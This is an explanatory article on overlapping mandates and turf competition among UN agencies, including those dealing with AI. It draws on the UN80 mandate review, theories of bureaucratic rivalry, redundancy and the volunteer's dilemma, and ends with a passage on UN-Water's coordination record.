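# Overlapping mandates and turf competition among agencies governing artificial intelligence

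## What does it mean for agencies to have overlapping mandates?

Mandates overlap when two or more agencies are entitled to act on the same matter. This happens when a subject spans areas of work that governments have assigned to different agencies. The United Nations divides its work among dozens of separately governed bodies, and artificial intelligence (AI) concerns many of them. The International Labour Organization (ILO) deals with AI's effects on jobs, the UN's education, science and culture organisation UNESCO with its ethics and its place in education, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) with networks and technical standards. Whether anyone is responsible for AI as a whole depends on what a mandate is, who grants it and who can withdraw it.

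### Where a mandate comes from

A mandate is the set of tasks and powers that a founding treaty, a resolution or a governing board gives an agency. UN officials also use the word for a single instruction. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) defines a mandate as a request or directive for action, set out in the UN Charter or in a resolution or decision of an intergovernmental organ (a body in which states make decisions).

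In the General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, a few states usually draft a resolution, a committee negotiates the wording, and the full membership adopts it. The Assembly uses the resolution to ask the Secretary-General or a named agency to do something, and an office then cites it in its budget to justify its need for staff. The work may not come with new money. By the United Nations' count, the Assembly ordered new work "within existing resources" in more than 15% of its 2024 resolutions, a phrase over four times as common as in 2000. Nearly half of active mandates also specify which entity is to do a task, which leaves the Secretary-General little room to choose a better-placed one.

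More than twenty UN intergovernmental bodies issue mandates, and few staff are assigned to look across all of them. Since 1990, an average of 20 subjects a year have appeared both in General Assembly resolutions and in those of the Economic and Social Council or the Human Rights Council. Much of the overlap therefore begins with states, which sometimes vote for mandates without a clear view of what they have already requested elsewhere.

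### Organs, offices, funds and agencies

The bodies known collectively as "the UN" differ in their legal status, their funding and whom they answer to.

| Kind of body | Example | What creates it | Main source of money | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental organ | Security Council | The UN Charter | The UN budget pays for its meetings and staff support | The states that sit on it |
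| Secretariat office | Office for Disarmament Affairs | Assembly resolutions and the Secretary-General's own decisions | The UN budget, plus donations | The Secretary-General, and through him the Assembly |
| Fund or programme | The children's fund UNICEF | An Assembly resolution | Donations | An executive board of states; the Secretary-General appoints its head |
| Specialized agency | ITU, UNESCO, ILO | Its own treaty | Dues from its own members, plus donations | Its own conference and council of members, which choose its head |

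The Security Council's decisions bind all UN members, whereas the General Assembly can mostly only make recommendations, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. The Council instructs states, peacekeeping missions and the Secretariat rather than running programmes itself.

The Charter makes the Secretary-General chief administrative officer of the United Nations, but he has little authority over the ITU, UNESCO and the ILO, which are legally separate organisations. The ITU, founded in 1865, and the ILO, founded in 1919, are both older than the UN. Their memberships also differ from the UN's. The United States left UNESCO in 1984 and again in 2018 while staying in the UN, and in the ILO employers' and workers' delegates vote beside governments. Each agency has a treaty that sets its purposes, a budget that its own members approve, and a head whom those members choose and the Secretary-General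 cannot dismiss. Agreements under the Charter tie the agencies to the UN, but they only allow the Economic and Social Council to consult the agencies and make recommendations, and the General Assembly to examine their administrative budgets and recommend changes. The UN therefore cannot order the ITU to drop a project because UNESCO has a similar one.

Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly in September 2026 that some reforms were within his power, but others needed a decision by the Assembly or another governing body (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary on the UN80 initiative*). A small case from 2025 illustrates this limit. Evaluators had recommended that agencies simply share their current workplans and fundraising plans with the resident coordinator, the UN's senior representative in a country. In the UNSDG's *Management Response* (2025), the members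 of the UN Sustainable Development Group, which brings together the bodies that work on development, answered separately. Seventeen accepted, including the ILO. Sixteen, including the ITU and UNESCO, accepted in part, and the humanitarian coordination office declined, saying it does no development work.

### What the Chief Executives Board can do

The Secretary-General chairs the Chief Executives Board for Coordination (CEB), where the heads of about thirty UN organisations meet. The World Bank and the International Monetary Fund are also members. The CEB is a coordination mechanism, a standing arrangement through which agencies share information and plan together but cannot command one another. Its members can agree on a common position, set up working groups, publish figures for the whole UN system and draft guidance that each head agrees to follow. They cannot assign a task to an agency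 without its consent, move money between agencies' budgets or cancel a programme that an agency's own members have approved. A head who makes a commitment at the CEB may still have to persuade the agency's governing body to support it.

States have recently asked more of the board without changing its powers. In a March 2026 resolution, the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, including as chair of the CEB, to facilitate coordination and the assignment of responsibilities across the system (text reproduced in Dodds, 2026, *UN 80 resolution on Mandate Creation, Implementation and Review*). He must do so consistently with the decisions of the organs that issued the mandates, which keeps the agencies' autonomy intact.

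### Overlap, duplication, conflict, gap and turf

Complaints about "overlap" often conflate several different things. In *UN Mandate Madness*, Hodge, an evaluator of UN programmes who argues that agencies should run more of them jointly, gives the example of adolescent girls. UNICEF works on girls' education and protection, the population fund UNFPA on their sexual and reproductive health, and UN Women on the laws and policies that govern their lives. These mandates overlap because all three agencies are entitled to act for the same girl, which is not in itself a problem.

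Duplication would occur if two of the agencies ran the same life-skills class in the same village without having planned it. Conflict would occur if one advised the ministry to teach contraception in school and another advised against it, since the ministry could not follow both. A mandate gap is a task that no agency has both the right and the means to do. There would be one if girls stayed away from class because the road was dangerous and none of the three agencies had both the right and the means to make it safe. Agencies engage in turf competition when they try to win or defend tasks, money and standing against one another. Hodge describes "joint" programmes in which each agency kept its own budget and barely coordinated after the launch. She attributes this partly to fear of losing visibility or influence, though this is one practitioner's judgement.

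The distinction between duplication and gaps matters because the remedies differ. Merging two agencies may end duplication without filling a gap. Gaps can also occur where agencies overlap heavily, as when three agencies work in a village and none does the one job that is necessary.

### Why a general-purpose technology produces overlap

States defined most UN mandates by human purposes, such as health, work, food, schooling and aircraft safety. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, the Internet or AI, is used across most of the economy, so it falls under many of these mandates. Electricity concerns a health agency because vaccines need refrigerators, a labour agency because electricians can be killed at work, and a farming agency because pumps need power. Each agency's claim is sound, and each new use of the technology gives another agency a claim without states amending a treaty.

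The technology that these applications share is harder to assign to an agency. The properties of an electrical generator or grid matter to every user, but mandates written for health, labour or farming do not cover them. The same reasoning suggests that many agencies will have a mandate for some use of AI, but none will have one for the general model behind those uses. This is not inevitable, because states can write a mandate around a technology, as they did for nuclear energy in 1957 with the International Atomic Energy Agency.

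### Who pays, and for what

Legal autonomy matters more because no single treasury pays for everything. UN bodies draw on three main kinds of contribution, which the United Nations (2024) distinguishes in its financial statistics. Assessed contributions are compulsory dues, set on a scale that a governing body approves. Voluntary core contributions are gifts that the agency may spend as its board decides. Earmarked funding is money given for a purpose the donor has chosen.

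Most UN income is now earmarked. According to Devex's *Inside the shrinking income of the United Nations*, voluntary contributions came to $46.8 billion in 2024, or 68.4% of UN income. Donors earmarked $41.4 billion of that, about 61% of total income. The UN MPTF Office's *Navigating Unprecedented Times*, on the 2025 edition of the UN's financing report, gave a similar share of three dollars in five. Another commonly cited figure, over 85% for 2023, is the earmarked share of voluntary contributions alone. *Donor-led assessments of the United Nations system organizations* (Achamkulangare and Bartsiotas, 2017) found that the funds and programmes already received 79% of their money as non-core contributions in 2015, up from 58% in 2007.

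Earmarking can encourage overlap because a government that wants a project can take it to any agency willing to run it, and an agency short of money has little reason to say that another is better suited. Many of the grants are also small. According to UN figures, more than 60% of grant transactions with governments in 2023 were for less than $1 million, and about three-quarters of all transactions accounted for only 16% of voluntary funds. Pooled funds, in which donors pay into a shared fund for several agencies, would weaken the incentive, but they received less than 10% of voluntary funding, well below the 30% target donors had set in a 2019 agreement with the UN.

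Core contributions to the UN's development bodies fell by 27% in 2025, the largest annual drop on record according to the Dag Hammarskjöld Foundation's *Cut to the Quick* (2026). UN officials had warned in the mandate review that falling funds would increase competition and reward opportunism by individual agencies.

### The UN80 mandate review

Guterres launched the UN80 Initiative in March 2025, the UN's eightieth year, with three strands of work: savings within existing arrangements, a review of mandates, and changes to the system's structure. The savings came fastest, and IISD's *Status Quo Untenable* put the 2026 cut in Secretariat posts at 21%. On structure, the Assembly agreed in September 2026 to merge two training bodies, while harder proposals, such as moving the work of the HIV programme UNAIDS into other agencies, were still under discussion.

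For the mandate review, published in July 2025, Guterres's staff tried to count what states had asked for and found more than 40,000 resolutions, decisions and presidential statements since 1946. Secretariat entities cited nearly 4,000 of these sources to justify their current budgets, and about 50 of the citations were to mandates that looked inactive. More than 85% of active mandates had no instructions on review or termination. The Secretariat serviced 27,000 meetings in 2024 and published over 1,100 reports, at a direct cost of more than $360 million. Nearly 65% of the reports had fewer than 2,000 downloads.

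Of these figures, shared citations come closest to measuring overlap. About half of the mandates cited in the budget's development section were cited by more than one entity, as were about a third of those in peace and security. This is evidence of overlap but not of duplication, as the reviewers partly concede. Many offices cite the 2030 Agenda, the UN's list of development goals, because states meant them all to work on it. Nobody measured how much work offices duplicated. The count also omits most of what matters for the specialized agencies, because it covers mandates from the General Assembly, the Security Council, the Economic and Social Council and their subsidiaries, but not those that the ITU's or UNESCO's own members adopt.

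The blogger casquebleu argues in *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review* that mandates are not the cause of duplication in the UN at all, so reformers will learn little from a registry of them. This goes too far, since many mandates name the entity that must act. But the funding figures lend the argument some support, because a donor can pay two agencies for the same work however clearly the resolutions divide it.

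States responded on 31 March 2026 by adopting resolution 80/251, the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026). The vote was 168 to 4, with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Russia against, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark resolution* (2026). Sponsors of a new mandate are now to circulate a short note covering its cost, existing mandates in the field and who would carry it out. New and renewed mandates are to contain review clauses.

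Results so far are modest. Secretariat staff reviewed more than 600 series of reports and found that they could combine fewer than 5% and change the frequency or format of about 10%. New Zealand, also speaking for Australia and Canada in the United Nations' *Ad hoc Working Group on Mandate Implementation Review* (2026), called this "a slow start". In August the working group's chairs proposed three core criteria for keeping, merging or retiring a mandate: whether it has met its objectives, what impact it has had, and how well it fits with related mandates. The chairs stressed that the criteria were only guidance, and states had not yet discussed them when Brattested and Wallace (2026) reported on 3 September in *Progress Report by the Co-Chairs of the Ad Hoc Working Group*. Thibault Camelli, in the Center on International Cooperation's *Walk the Talk* (2026), described the Assembly's autumn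 committee season as the first real test of whether delegations would keep their promises. The Secretary-General's list of inactive, duplicative and completed mandates is due by the end of December 2026, and the working group has until April 2027 to finish.

Even a strict review would not extend to the agencies' own mandates. The resolution calls on other intergovernmental organs to examine their own mandates under their own procedures, so the members of the ITU, UNESCO and the ILO would decide what, if anything, those agencies should give up.

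## Why do agencies compete for turf, and can overlap cause gaps?

When states ask an agency to give up work, its officials have their own interests in how it responds. Scholars have two main explanations of these interests, that officials want their agency to grow or that they want to keep control of the work it already does. The difference matters for mandate gaps because officials who want growth should take on any neglected task that comes with money, whereas officials who guard their independence may refuse it.

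### Territory and autonomy

The economist Anthony Downs gave an influential account of turf in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964), which assumes that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. Some are "climbers", who want power, income and prestige, and some are "conservers", who want security and convenience. Others are loyal to a policy, to their organisation or to society as a whole, but they also want influence. Bureaus do not sell most of their output on a market, so no profit figure shows whether the work is worth its cost.

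According to Downs, each bureau claims a "territory" of policy, defends it and tries to expand it. The borders stay vague because bureaus depend on one another technically, and a decision in one office can upset the plans of another. Downs thought fights over territory could be quite rational, even though they often look like petty jealousy, because a bureau that controls the neighbouring decisions is safer from surprises.

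He also saw that wanting to avoid such fights could leave work undone. Officials may write policies too narrow for the problem, or ignore the neighbouring bureau even though each one's policy depends on the other's. Some tasks go to no bureau. His example was eliminating organised crime in the United States, which he thought required a depth of shared conviction among staff that bureaus find risky and expensive to create.

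The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agencies often value autonomy, the freedom to run their own work without rivals or close oversight, more than growth. The policy consultant and blogger davekasten collects many of Wilson's examples in a review of the book. The US Agriculture Department tried to give away food stamps, which made up two-thirds of its budget. The FBI did not want money for narcotics work, because its agents could not "solve" drug trafficking as they could a kidnapping. The armed services accepted smaller budgets in exchange for less Pentagon oversight. Social Security staff had cheered longer opening hours when their job was sending out pensions, but their morale collapsed when they also had to judge who was truly disabled.

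Work can go undone even when only one agency holds the mandate. In another of Wilson's examples, federal workplace-safety inspectors wrote up minor breaches of clear rules and neglected more serious health hazards that were harder to measure. Wilson also advised agency heads to be wary of joint ventures and to avoid tasks that would divide or anger their supporters. That may be good advice for any one head, but if they all follow it, no agency takes on the contentious tasks.

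Wilson chose his cases to make a point and did not count how often agencies accept new work, so his cases cannot show which motive is more common. Ellison (1995), in *A conceptual framework for analyzing bureaucratic politics and autonomy*, also preferred autonomy to "bureaucratic power" as an explanation of what agencies do. In practice the two motives can reinforce each other. Sales (2010), in *Share and Share Alike*, examined why American intelligence agencies hoard information. An agency whose reports impress policymakers can expect a larger budget. It also gains prestige, which gets policymakers to listen to it and helps it fend off rivals. An agency that hands a good lead to another agency gives up some of these benefits.

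After the attacks of September 2001, Congress ordered the agencies to share information. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 set no penalty for refusing, and Sales judged that it had little, if any, effect on the incentive to hoard information. The UN's Chief Executives Board is in a weaker position than Congress because it cannot order agencies to share.

For UN agencies, growth and autonomy can also conflict. An agency head who accepts every earmarked grant will run a larger organisation but have less say over its work.

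### When does an agency share a task?

*Turf Wars* (Herrera, Reuben and Ting, 2016) models this rivalry as a two-player game. One player, the originator, starts with control of a project and can keep it, hand it to the other player or share it. Whoever has the project then decides whether to work on it, at a cost *k*. A player who works produces output equal to their ability, a number between 0 and 1.

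Both players value the total output, x₁ + x₂, at a rate *m*. They also compete for a prize, such as public credit or a promotion, which is worth β for each unit of total output. If they share the project, the originator's chance of winning the prize is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The originator's payoffs when both would work are therefore:

- Share: m(x₁ + x₂) + β(x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 − k
- Keep: (m + β)x₁ − k

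In this model, sharing a project makes it bigger, but the originator risks losing the prize. A turf war occurs when the originator keeps the project even though sharing would leave the two players better off in total.

With the values that Herrera and his colleagues used in their laboratory, putting more of the reward into the prize can make the originator keep a project it would otherwise share. Suppose the originator's ability is 0.75, the partner's is 0.95, and work costs 220 points. With m = 38 and β = 304, the originator earns about 51 points by sharing and 37 by keeping, so it shares. With more of the reward in the prize (m = 9.5 and β = 361), it earns about 42 points by sharing and 58 by keeping, so it keeps the project. The pair then earn 65 points together, when they could have earned 206.

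Only originators of moderate ability start turf wars in this setting. Very able originators can expect a good share of the prize even against a strong partner, and weak ones would produce too little alone to justify the effort.

In the experiment, 192 people at Columbia University played 60 rounds each, with a new random partner each time. They divided the prize according to relative output instead of leaving it to chance. Originators kept the project 84% of the time where the model predicted a turf war and less than 6% of the time where it predicted sharing. Total earnings were 31% of the maximum in the turf-war condition and 89% where the model predicted collaboration.

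The 84% comes from only one of the twelve combinations of ability and prize tested. The players were also anonymous strangers who could not bargain or build up trust, as agencies can over decades. But long acquaintance does not always help. Herrera and colleagues cite Wilson's earlier work on the US Drug Enforcement Administration. The agency gave its regional offices investigation money according to their past arrests, so agents had reason to keep leads on a smuggling network to themselves, even when the network crossed several regions. When the agency set up joint task forces, regional offices were reluctant to lend them their best people.

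The model fits the UN imperfectly. An originator in the game can shut the partner out, whereas UNESCO cannot bar the ITU from a subject that the ITU's own treaty covers. An agency can still hold its own conference, keep its data to itself or approach a donor alone. Competition is also not always harmful in the model. When the prize was very small, players had too little reason to work, so the best results came from a prize large enough to encourage effort but not so large that originators hoarded projects.

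### When overlap makes a system more reliable

The classic defence of overlap is political scientist Landau's 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder, but the pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft. Landau wrote that a commercial airliner is "a very redundant system" and is reliable for that reason.

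Administrative reformers tended to want one unit for each task, with no duplication. Such a system works only if every unit works. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), an Acquisition Talk blog post that quotes Landau at length, shows that if each step in a 100-step process succeeds 99% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 36.6% of the time.

Backup agencies make it less likely that a hazard will be missed. Landau drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. Suppose one agency misses a hazard with probability 0.2, or one time in five. If three agencies look for it independently, with three times the effort, the probability that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or one in 125.

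Landau also thought overlap was useful because it allows comparison. In a passage reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he warned that an organisation with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. The blog gives the example of rocket launches, for which the US Defense Department was paying over $400 million each on average before a competitor, SpaceX, showed that one could cost under $100 million.

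Jonathan Bendor, another political scientist, developed Landau's argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985), a study of public transport in American cities. Backups can be useful even if they don't fail independently, but they help less as their failures become more alike. This is a serious problem for UN agencies, which often share donors, member governments and expert advisers, and so are liable to overlook the same things.

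Mandates can also create a shared blind spot. Suppose that 10% of hazards lie outside every agency's mandate, so all the agencies miss them, and that each agency's overall miss rate is still 0.2. Each agency must then miss a fraction *q* of the remaining 90%, where 0.1 + 0.9q = 0.2, which gives q = 1/9. If three agencies miss those remaining hazards independently, the share of all hazards that all three miss is 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³, or about 0.101. That is more than twelve times the 0.008 in the first calculation, and adding agencies with the same blind spot could not bring it below 0.1. Evaluating the agencies one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each agency's miss rate is 0.2 in both cases.

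Agencies that look like backups for each other on an organisation chart often are not. In *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, a paper on military planning, Blanken and Lepore distinguish "true redundancy" from expanded capacity, portfolio diversification and mission overlap. For instance, two agencies that inspect different factories expand capacity, but neither will catch the other's mistakes.

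Redundancy also burdens the people who deal with the agencies. Xiong, Wang and colleagues found in *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* that redundancy raised contractors' compliance costs in partnerships between public bodies and private firms in China. For a health ministry that reports to five UN bodies, the comparable burden would be staff time.

### When each agency waits for another

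Landau's arithmetic does not account for the fact that officials, unlike machine parts, can choose to leave a job to someone else. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) models how a political principal, who gives the agencies their orders, chooses how many of them to put on a task. Extra agencies can help when their preferences differ from the principal's. They help less if even one agency already wants roughly what the principal wants, and they can be unnecessary if the principal can take the task away from an agency that does it badly. But several agencies may achieve less than one, because each would rather let another do the work.

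Ting's results support arguments both for and against overlapping mandates at the UN. The Secretary-General cannot take a task away from a specialized agency, which strengthens the case for having a second agency work on it. But he also cannot stop the two agencies from leaving the work to each other.

Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* similarly argues that when several bodies must approve a bill, each may read it less closely because the others will read it too. Occasionally, a bill passes that nobody has examined carefully.

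The sociologist Andreas Diekmann gave the problem its simplest mathematical form in 1985, in a game called the volunteer's dilemma. Applied to agencies, the game gives each of *n* agencies a benefit *b* if at least one of them deals with a problem. An agency that acts gives up *c*, which is smaller than *b*. The probability that an agency waits is *q*.

1. An agency that acts gets b − c for certain.
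2. An agency that waits gets *b* only if at least one of the other n − 1 agencies acts. All of them wait with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so waiting is worth b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) on average.
3. Agencies will choose at random only if the two options are worth the same, since otherwise each would always take the better one. Setting b − c equal to b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹) gives qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).
4. Nobody acts if all *n* agencies wait, which happens with probability qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)).

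If the burden of acting is a quarter of the benefit, an agency on its own would always act. The chance that nobody acts is 6.25% (0.25²) with two agencies, 12.5% with three and about 17.7% with five. Each agency acts 75% of the time when there are two, but only 29% of the time when there are five, and the extra agencies do not make up for that drop.

| Number of agencies | Chance that all miss a hazard, if they fail independently | The same, if 10% of hazards lie outside every mandate | Chance that nobody acts in the volunteer's dilemma (c/b = 0.25) |
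|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.111 | 0.0625 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.100 | 0.177 |

Overlap can therefore cause a gap, at least in theory. In the last column, every agency has the right and the means to act, yet the problem goes unattended more often as the number of agencies rises. The people who needed the work done are no better off than they would be with a mandate gap, though strictly this is not one.

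The formula depends on the strong assumptions that all the agencies face the same costs and benefits and know it, that one agency's action is enough, and that nobody punishes those who wait. It also assumes that the agencies decide only once, at the same time and without talking to each other. UN agencies talk constantly and face the same problems year after year, so the figures illustrate a mechanism but do not estimate how often it occurs.

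The same game also has *n* other equilibria, in which one particular agency acts and the rest rely on it. Clearly assigning the task to one agency can produce such an equilibrium, even without the power to punish, because that agency knows that nobody else will step in. A donor can also help by covering most of the cost. If c/b falls from 0.25 to 0.05, the chance that none of five agencies acts drops from 0.177 to about 0.024. But if the cost to an agency exceeds its benefit, it will not act even when it is alone. Clearer mandates cannot fix that, so someone has to fund the work or require it.

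Giving each task its own agency is not always better. After the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the American housing crash, policymakers reorganised the responsible agencies to give each a sharper focus. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) uses a formal model to show that competing missions can blur an agency's priorities, but that separating those missions can be worse when the underlying tasks need coordination.

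### Regime complexes and forum shopping

Most of these theories describe agencies within one national government. UN agencies answer to separate assemblies of states, and the states can choose where to take an issue. In 2004 the political scientists Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no agreed hierarchy among them. They studied plant genetic resources, the seeds and genes that breeders and drug companies use. Trade rules on patents, a convention on plant breeders' rights, the Convention on Biological Diversity and a treaty under the UN's food agency all affected who could own or use these resources. Negotiators had to fit new rules around old ones. Sometimes they deliberately wrote a rule in one body that clashed with a rule in another, hoping to force a change.

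Such a complex encourages forum shopping, which means taking an issue to the institution most likely to give the answer one wants. In the 1980s the United States and other rich countries wanted stronger protection for patents and copyright. Developing countries had resisted this in the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for intellectual property. The rich countries took the issue to trade talks, where they could offer access to their markets in return, and obtained a binding agreement in 1994. Developing countries later argued their own case in bodies that dealt with biodiversity, food and health.

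Forum shopping gives agencies another reason to compete for turf, since an agency that offers a powerful state a convenient answer may win authority over the issue. It also lets states create gaps on purpose. A government that wants nothing done can send an issue to a body that has no power over it, or keep moving it between bodies. From outside, this is hard to tell apart from agencies failing to coordinate.

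Keohane and Victor took a more favourable view in a 2011 article on climate change. They argued that when states' interests diverge and nobody knows which policies will work, a single comprehensive treaty may be out of reach, and a looser complex of institutions may do better than waiting for one. Gevers (2018), in *The Merits and Demerits of Fragmentation in the Global Water Governance Architecture*, summarises the advantages they claimed as flexibility across issues and adaptability over time. Gevers also cites critics of the fragmented institutions for water, who complain of weak leadership, inadequate funding and persistent policy gaps. Both sides could be right, since institutions that adapt easily to new problems may still neglect existing ones that are expensive to fix.

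Thomas Gehring and Benjamin Faude argued in 2014 that overlapping institutions tend to develop a division of labour without a central authority imposing it. Many states belong to several of the institutions, and contradictory rules are a nuisance to governments that have to apply them all, so these states have reason to steer each institution towards what it does best. The institutions adapt in order to keep their authority. The process should work best where the same states belong to both institutions and value both, and worst where opposed groups of states each favour a different institution.

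This account plausibly explains how duplication and conflict might decline, but it offers less hope that gaps will close. Two institutions can divide existing work without overlap and still both avoid a task they find expensive or politically dangerous. Conflicting rules annoy governments enough that they act, but there may be no government pressing for a neglected task to be done.

### Predictions for the four cases

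The turf-war model, in which agencies fight over work, and the volunteer's dilemma, in which they avoid it, can both hold if tasks differ in what they bring to the agency that does them. A conference, a flagship report or a new set of principles brings credit and often a donor. Maintaining a dull database, telling a powerful member state that it has broken its promises, or paying for a service year after year brings expense and trouble. Agencies are therefore likely to crowd into visible, fundable tasks and leave expensive or contentious ones undone, even within a single subject.

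The histories of water, HIV, climate finance and the Internet can serve as test cases for this prediction. Stronger evidence would be that several agencies were entitled to do a task that states or evaluators had recognised as necessary, but all of them neglected it while competing over something easier to fund. Counting the agencies on each task is not enough, because a crowded task may simply be the most useful one.

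What happens after a reform can also help explain why a gap arose. If agencies were waiting for one another, the gap should shrink once states make one of them responsible and give it enough money. If states make an agency responsible but withhold the money, data or legal powers it needs, they probably did not want the work done. If an agency has all of these and still avoids the task, Wilson's explanation becomes more likely.

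A joint programme with its own budget should get its members to share more than a committee that relies on goodwill, provided that the members receive credit for joint results. If they still raise funds separately under their own names, the turf-war model implies that they will keep their best projects to themselves. Gehring and Faude's theory implies that duplication should fall over the years either way, without orders from above. It would count against the theory if agencies with nearly identical memberships were still duplicating one another's work after decades, especially where donors continued to pay for both.

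## What has UN-Water achieved without authority over its members?

UN-Water coordinates the UN's work on water and sanitation but cannot give orders to the agencies that do it. More than 30 UN organisations run water and sanitation programmes, and none of them deals with water alone. UN-Water says this is because water is part of all the UN's main areas of work. The World Health Organization (WHO) works on safe drinking water, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) on irrigation, UNESCO on the science of water, and the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) on rivers that cross borders. States could still have created a water agency, as they did for nuclear energy, but they never have.

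### From a three-person secretariat to UN-Water

In 1977 a UN conference in Mar del Plata, Argentina, produced an action plan that mapped which agencies did what on water. The Intersecretariat Group for Water Resources then coordinated the work, with a secretariat of three people in New York. In 1992 the group became part of a subcommittee under the committee of agency heads that preceded the Chief Executives Board (CEB). According to *External Review of UN-Water* (Keen and Ratynska, 2009), a review in 1998–99 found that this subcommittee held meetings and produced documents but offered little leadership and was not really "addressing gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies".

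The UN later disbanded the subcommittee, but its members kept meeting informally, and in 2003 the CEB endorsed UN-Water as the subcommittee's successor. UN-Water inherited the gaps and overlaps but gained no power to remove them. Its governing body may point out where agencies could rationalise their work, but it has no direct authority over their mandates (Schubert and Gupta 2013, *Comparing Global Coordination Mechanisms on Energy, Environment, and Water*).

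### Who belongs and who decides

UN-Water had 26 members in 2009 and 36 by March 2026, all of them UN bodies with some mandate for water. It also had 52 partners, such as professional associations and civil society groups, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *43rd UN-Water Meeting* (2026). The Bulletin's event page, also titled *43rd UN-Water Meeting* (Wagner and Romoli, 2026), gives the number of partners as 49.

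UN-Water's highest operational decision-making body consists of a Senior Programme Manager from each member and meets twice a year. The chair used to rotate among the members by election. Now the agency heads choose one of their own after consultations in the CEB. The current chair, Alvaro Lario, runs the International Fund for Agricultural Development. He can speak to other agency heads as an equal but cannot instruct them. The managers elect a vice-chair, and a senior official of the UN's economic and social affairs department serves as secretary. UN-Water reports to the CEB through the board's programme committee, which later set up a similar working group on AI.

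A trust fund pays for UN-Water's core functions and joint projects. Britain started it in 2007 with a pledge of £900,000 over three years, and Norway and Sweden joined in 2008. Schubert and Gupta put its budget at about $2 million a year. Members fund their own water programmes, so UN-Water has much less to offer them than a joint programme such as UNAIDS does.

UN-Water is supposed to coordinate and leave implementation to its members and partners, but it has found this division hard to maintain. In *UN-Water External Review*, the official reply to Keen and Ratynska's review, Steduto, Adeel and colleagues conceded that UN-Water had no mandate to implement but was doing more of it as it became more active. The group included UN-Water's outgoing and incoming chairs.

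### A common voice

Keen and Ratynska, who worked for a British consultancy, carried out the first external review of UN-Water in 2009. They interviewed 45 people and sent a questionnaire to 75, of whom 21 replied. Nobody had set targets or recorded a baseline in 2003, so they relied mostly on people's opinions of UN-Water, which they checked against documents. According to UN-Water's breakdown, 21 of the people consulted came from member agencies and only four from donors.

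Most of them agreed that communication and coordination had improved at the global level, and all saw a need for such a body. Although they were insiders, their praise for UN-Water's global work is easier to believe because they were also frank about its failings within countries.

UN-Water's best-known joint product is the *World Water Development Report*, which it now releases every year. The 2026 edition drew on 43 members and partners. People interviewed in 2009 generally valued the report, but some complained that consulting the members had turned into negotiating with each of them.

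UN-Water also counts the sixth Sustainable Development Goal (SDG 6) among its successes. States adopted the goal in 2015, and it covers water resources and pollution as well as drinking water and sanitation. UN-Water says its members' pooled technical advice helped shape the goal. That is plausible, but it is UN-Water's own account, and states might have adopted something similar without the advice.

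The publicity figures are weaker evidence because they don't show whether anyone did anything differently. UN-Water's vice-chair reported that World Water Day 2025 had reached 63.5 billion social media accounts, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *42nd UN-Water Meeting* (2025). That is several times the world's population, so the figure must count the same people repeatedly. For 2026 the potential reach was 26.5 billion, with 1.7 million engagements.

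Publicity work attracts volunteers. In March 2026, 19 organisations joined the task force for World Water Day 2027. Six months earlier, the group that tries to get water issues into the UN's environmental treaties reported that it lacked the capacity to follow the work on biodiversity and desertification. Joining a task force takes little effort, so the comparison is only weak evidence, but it fits the expectation that agencies volunteer for visible work and leave duller tasks short of staff.

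### Shared data on the water goal

UN-Water's strongest achievement is probably its joint monitoring of SDG 6. Each indicator has one or more custodian agencies that compile the figures. For example, WHO and UNICEF cover drinking water, and UNECE and UNESCO cover cooperation over shared rivers. Since 2015 the Integrated Monitoring Initiative has brought the custodians together under one steering committee. They coordinate their requests to governments for data, publish the results in a single portal and write joint reports on the whole goal.

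The consultancy PEMConsult reviewed the initiative's work from January 2019 to February 2022 by reading project documents, conducting interviews and attending an online workshop. UN-Water's *External Mid-term Review of IMI-SDG6 Phase 2 Management Response* (2022) reproduces the recommendations with replies. The reviewers saw positive signs in the support for countries and in the reporting of most global indicators, though water quality data remained especially hard to collect in developing countries.

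The division of labour helps explain this success. A custodian knows that no other agency will compile its indicator, so it has little reason to wait for one to act, and it gets credit for the result. UN-Water is only partly responsible, however, because WHO and UNICEF's monitoring of drinking water and sanitation is older than UN-Water, and Schubert and Gupta found it still working quite independently.

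The initiative has done less well at getting governments to use the figures. UN-Water acknowledged that countries had not taken up the data as intended. It added that the initiative was accountable only for its outputs, such as databases and training, because it had little influence over what governments did with them. The initiative estimated that only 15 to 20 countries had a monitoring team covering several sectors. PEMConsult advised the initiative to focus on 25 to 30 countries, and the managers partly agreed.

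Spending was also hard to track. The plan was to spend 54% of the budget in 2019 and 2020, but reported spending fell well short. The managers denied a systematic underspend, blamed the pandemic and late payments, and noted that some agencies reported only audited amounts. Some agencies had also spent other donors' money first because it came with tighter conditions. PEMConsult wanted more detailed and timely accounts, but the managers replied that the agencies' policies did not allow official reports in any other format or timeframe. The steering committee therefore relied on an informal yearly summary, which was sometimes incomplete.

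### What UN-Water could not do

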